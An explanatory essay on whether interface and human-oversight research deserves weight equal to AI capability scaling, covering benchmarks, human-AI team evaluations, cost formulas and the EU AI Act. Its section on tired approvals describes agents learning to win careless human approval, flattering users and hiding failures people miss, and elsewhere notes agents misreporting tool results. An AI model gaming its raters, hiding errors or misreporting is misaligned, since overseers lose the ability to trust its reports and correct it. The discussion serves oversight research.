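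Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, ask developers to treat the needs of people who oversee agents "at the same level of importance as AI agent capability". Some of those needs have little to do with interfaces, such as breaks, regular practice at doing the task without AI, and a job that does not reward approving as much as possible.

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to evaluate people and AI as teams, while continuing to test AI on its own. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, similarly ask the field to use tests that people and AI take together more often. Of these proposals, the blog post and the paper on overseers come closest to claiming that interface research deserves equal weight. Both discuss the importance of the research, which doesn't directly determine its budget.

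### Whether a better model is enough

In the medical trial described earlier, people using the models named relevant conditions far less often than the models did alone. This is good evidence that people's results depend on more than the model's score.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model that does a job best is also the best at helping with it. On seven work tasks, each model either did the job itself or wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did the job. On five of the seven, the model that did the job best was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the weaker model did better without advice than with advice from any of the models. Doing a task and helping with it therefore seem to be different skills. But the worker and the judges in this experiment were all language models. A person might ignore bad advice that a weak model would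 follow, or only skim good advice.

People can also help an AI system. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Most of the jobs were simple and well defined. Expert freelancers graded the results against a list of requirements and commented on each one. The agents then retried jobs they had failed.

| Model behind the agent | Jobs completed at first attempt | After one round of feedback |
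|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

These gains probably overstate what ordinary feedback would achieve. The comments came from people applying the scoring criteria, so the agents learned exactly where they had lost marks. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of a second attempt. Upwork, which earns money when clients hire people, ran the study using models from 2025.

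The evidence is more mixed on whether interface failures will persist as models improve. Better models have made the wording of requests less important. They still have no access to preferences the user hasn't stated, though they may detect the gap and prompt the user to fill it. Checking outputs can get harder as mistakes become rarer and agents produce more to read. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which training models to reason better increased "tool hallucination", where an agent invents a tool or misreports what a real one returned.

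To test this premise directly, researchers would have to repeat the same user experiment with each new generation of models, and few have done so. The limited evidence suggests that help wording requests will matter less over time, while help checking results will matter at least as much as it does now.

### What benchmarks reward

Machine learning researchers usually consider a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this convention steers developers towards replacing people. It also gives developers little reason to improve skills that a system needs only when it works with a person, such as asking clarifying questions, adapting to the person's expertise or helping them learn.

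Part of the case is economic. Technology that complements workers tends to raise their productivity and can raise wages, while technology that replaces them can lower wages and increase inequality. Someone who accepts this reasoning might want to develop AI that works with people even where AI alone is more accurate, so experiments on accuracy can't settle the whole dispute.

Benchmarks plausibly direct effort, because they make progress visible and let laboratories compare themselves. It is harder to say how much they matter compared with customers and revenue. Researchers can also change what a benchmark rewards without involving human participants. The knowledge test described earlier, for example, penalises wrong guesses.

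*JobBench* (2026) scores agents on 130 tasks from 35 occupations, chosen because workers said they would like to delegate them. The best of 36 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%. Developers who try to raise that score will be working on tasks that people want to hand over. But the agents do the tasks alone, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a worker could spot a bad result.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson's alternative is the centaur evaluation, named after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse. A person and an AI system do a task together, and the organisers specify who takes part, what interface they use and how to score the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* expresses the outcome as a function:

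Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here Y is the performance of a team using model i, K is the amount of computation, and L is the number of minutes the person spends. When L is zero, Y is the AI's performance alone, and when K is zero, Y is the person's performance alone.

Suppose the claims reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 100 claims. The reviewer alone gets 70 right, the tool alone 80, and the two together 82. The reviewer's 1,000 minutes add two right answers to the tool's 80, or one for every 500 minutes. If a new screen raised the joint score to 86 in the same time, each added right answer would take about 167 minutes. An ordinary benchmark would not show this improvement, because the model has not changed. A centaur evaluation measures better screens and better models on the same scale, which is necessary for deciding how much effort each deserves. The Stanford project's evaluations are still in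 preparation.

The choice of tasks can limit what such a test reveals. Luo and colleagues found that models working alone did about equally badly on the easy and hard problems in their programming test. They concluded that the models' main difficulty was working out what the problem required and planning a solution. But they had kept only problems that models usually failed, which partly explains the similar results across difficulty levels.

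Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation, so that not every version of a model needs a study with people:

- Standalone benchmarks screen models for basic ability. They are fast and cheap.
- Simulated teamwork, in which software stands in for the person, lets developers compare designs quickly at moderate cost.
- Tests with real participants are for systems close to release, or for setting a baseline in a new field.

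A proposed first test with people would use real problems from open-source software projects. Participants would work alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI that works separately and returns its results. The test would also include an AI working alone. Researchers would measure code quality, completion time, whether participants accepted the right suggestions, and how well they could program without help before and after the test.

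The simulated tier is the weak point of this scheme, because some of the simulated users described earlier noticed errors that real people miss. An interface that helps people notice errors would show little benefit with such users, and might be rejected before tests with real people could show its value. Kulveit and colleagues recommend simulation only for screening, but this mistake would occur during screening. Developers could guard against it by testing a random sample of rejected designs with real participants.

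### Training on tired approvals

Mitchell and colleagues describe how neglecting overseers could also make models worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove. Tired overseers approve plans quickly. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer then has less reason to look closely and approves even faster.

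Suppose ten of every 100 plans contain a mistake, and the reviewer approves all the sound ones. With detailed plans, the reviewer catches six of the ten mistakes and approves 94 plans. With short, confident summaries, the reviewer catches one mistake and approves 99 plans. A developer who trains the agent to win approval will favour the summaries, even though the reviewer then misses nine mistakes instead of four.

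This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever people approve outputs that careful checking would reject. Mitchell and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, with the human rater as the part of the reward system that the model exploits. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to notice and hide the others.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and the evidence supports some of its steps better than others. Users of coding agents approve almost everything, and testers missed most of the dangerous commands planted among permission requests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. It is less clear how much developers train on approvals without correcting for careless ones. Developers are also replacing some human feedback with feedback from other models. Mitchell and colleagues see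 this as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting models, but it would also weaken the link between tired overseers and training, unless the models giving the feedback had themselves been trained on human approvals.

One remedy is to plant known errors among an agent's outputs and record how many the overseer catches. In the example, planted errors would reveal that the catch rate had fallen from 60% to 10% while approvals were rising. Developers could then give less weight to approvals from people who had stopped checking, and employers could offer overseers a break when they miss an error. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff. Overseers might also learn to look for the planted errors and neglect real ones.

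### How much research there is now

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 used terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a technique, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people.

The search could have missed human studies that used different terms, and some of the papers may never have claimed that their methods helped users. But the share of papers with human studies is so low that these problems don't change the conclusion much. Even if the search found only one in ten of them, the true share would still be about 7%.

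This is good evidence that researchers who work on explanations rarely test them on people, but weaker evidence about interface research in general. The 2026 meta-analysis described earlier drew on 420 papers about experiments with generative AI, counting only peer-reviewed papers that met its criteria. Neither count measures money or staff. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on interface research, and much of what they learn about users may never appear in a paper. It is therefore hard to say how far the present ratio of interface research to scaling is from equal.

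### Objections

Better models will reduce the need for interfaces. If a model responded correctly to half-formed requests and made no mistakes, its users would have nothing to check or fix. Work on today's interfaces would then have addressed a temporary problem. People may also adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one is close to building an agent that never fails. They add that users want conflicting things, so a system flexible enough to serve them all will sometimes do something one of them didn't want. They think the comparison with search engines fails because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to approve steps in a plan already running. These replies are convincing where only the user knows what a good result is, but less so where an automated check can make the judgement.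 The check in Claude Code blocked many more dangerous commands than people did, so its designers did better by asking people less often than by improving the question.

**Designs go out of date with each release.** Several experiments in earlier sections used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and the same displays may not have the same effect with current models. A laboratory that waits for the results of such an experiment may have replaced the model before they arrive.

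Findings about people last longer than findings about a particular screen. Bainbridge's 1983 account of automation, for example, still describes the supervision of agents well. Researchers can also make results last longer by reporting a design's effect separately for right and wrong outputs, so that readers can recalculate its value when the error rate changes. Benchmark results go out of date too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that many benchmarks stop distinguishing between models soon after models become good at them, so the risk of outdated results is no reason to favour benchmarking over interface research.

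On average, a person and an AI working together perform worse than the better of the two alone. If the AI is the better one, a new interface might only narrow that gap, while an insurer, for example, could eliminate it by removing the human reviewer.

Yi and colleagues give a formula for when a person is worth paying for. The expected value of a method is its success rate times the value of the task, minus its cost. A method that includes a person is better when the task is worth more than:

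V* = (c_H − c_L) / (s_H − s_L)

Here c_H and s_H are the cost and success rate with the person, and c_L and s_L are those of the AI alone. Claude Sonnet 4 completed about 40% of jobs alone and 51% after feedback. If the agent cost $1 a job and the feedback another $11, the feedback would be worth buying for jobs worth more than 11/0.11, or $100. The objection succeeds if the AI alone does at least as well as the pair, because then no task is valuable enough to justify the cost of the person.

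But interface research is one way to find out which case applies, and people add something on many tasks despite the average loss. A system without a reviewer also still needs an interface. Patients whose claims it refuses need to understand why and be able to contest the refusal, and somebody at the insurer has to notice if it starts refusing the wrong claims. The objection does rule out the version of the equal-weight argument that assumes the goal is always to keep a person in each decision.

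**Human studies are slow.** Developers can run a benchmark in hours, whereas a study with people needs ethical approval, recruitment and enough participants to overcome the differences between them. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

n = 16 / g²

An experiment needs 400 people for each version of a system to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Comparing two versions at $20 a person would cost $16,000, which is little for a company that trains large models. Delay is a more serious problem. For example, Bean and colleagues published their medical trial in 2026 with data from autumn 2024.

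Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers could share platforms and participants, much as drug companies pay specialist firms to recruit for clinical trials. They cite LMArena, a leaderboard on which many people compare answers from chat models, as proof that human evaluation can work at scale. LMArena is a good precedent for recruitment, but it ranks models by preference and doesn't test how well people do with them, so researchers would need a different way to measure performance. The established methods of human-computer interaction don't meet that need. Kulveit and colleagues point out that questionnaires, think-aloud sessions and trained observers cannot handle hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries.

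*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023) proposed a compromise in which researchers use a range of methods and acknowledge where each falls short on realism or cost. This works for comparing designs, but when a medical assistant is about to reach the public, a delay of some months seems justified to learn how patients will use it.

**Firms already fund interface research as product work.** Companies have strong reasons to make their software easy to use, and they have money, staff and millions of users. Anthropic, for example, ran and published the experiment on permission requests described earlier.

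Companies will pay for research that makes a product more attractive, but the experiments on explanations showed that the designs people like do not always reduce their errors. A company that follows its customers' preferences could therefore spend heavily on interfaces and make overreliance worse. Research on how people rely on AI also helps competitors, who can use a published finding without paying for it. These are the usual reasons for publicly funding research, and they apply more to studies of reliance than to studies of menus and layout.

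### What "equal" could mean

Equal money would be hard to spend. A billion dollars of computation would pay for about 60,000 experiments like the one above, far more than researchers could design or interpret. The right split depends on what each kind of spending achieves. In a simple model:

Benefit = Cᵃ × Uᵇ

C is spending on capability, U is spending on making systems usable, and a and b, which nobody has measured, are how strongly the benefit responds to each. The best split gives interface research a share of b/(a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, that share is a quarter. It is a half only if a and b are equal, meaning that a 1% increase in either kind of spending would bring the same benefit. In this model, a capable system that nobody can use is worth nothing, but that alone doesn't justify an equal budget.

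Equal numbers of papers would also be a poor target. Making half of the papers Suh and colleagues counted human studies would require about 9,000 of them, and many would probably be small online experiments done to meet the target. A more useful rule would be that authors who claim their method helps people must test it on people.

Equal staffing is more realistic than equal funding, because much of the money for scaling goes to computers, while the money for interface research goes mainly to people. But a large interface team can still have little influence. If it receives a finished model a week before launch, it can reword a warning, but it can't change how the model expresses doubt or when it asks for permission.

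The most practical way to give interface research equal weight may be to count it equally in decisions about release. Kulveit and colleagues ask developers to report how well people work with a new model alongside its benchmark scores. A stricter version would let a poor result with users delay a release, as a poor result on a safety test might. Similarly, an insurer could refuse to install a fraud tool until its reviewers, using the actual screen, catch at least half of the tool's wrong labels in a trial. This approach costs much less than equal funding and applies only where mistakes matter enough.

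The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this by requiring human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, providers must design such systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

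The requirement does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as decisions about access to education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

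Article 14 sets legal requirements for the interface, but it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider could meet the wording about automation bias with an on-screen warning, but general warnings don't help people choose which outputs to check. The standards still being prepared could require evidence from user tests, and the delay gives researchers more time to develop those tests.

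The EU AI Act fits AI agents poorly. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act's oversight duties suit systems with a fixed purpose better than systems meant to work largely without people. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are high-risk only if they are part of a regulated product or intended for one of the listed uses. A general-purpose agent that writes software or pays bills may therefore reach users without having to meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14.
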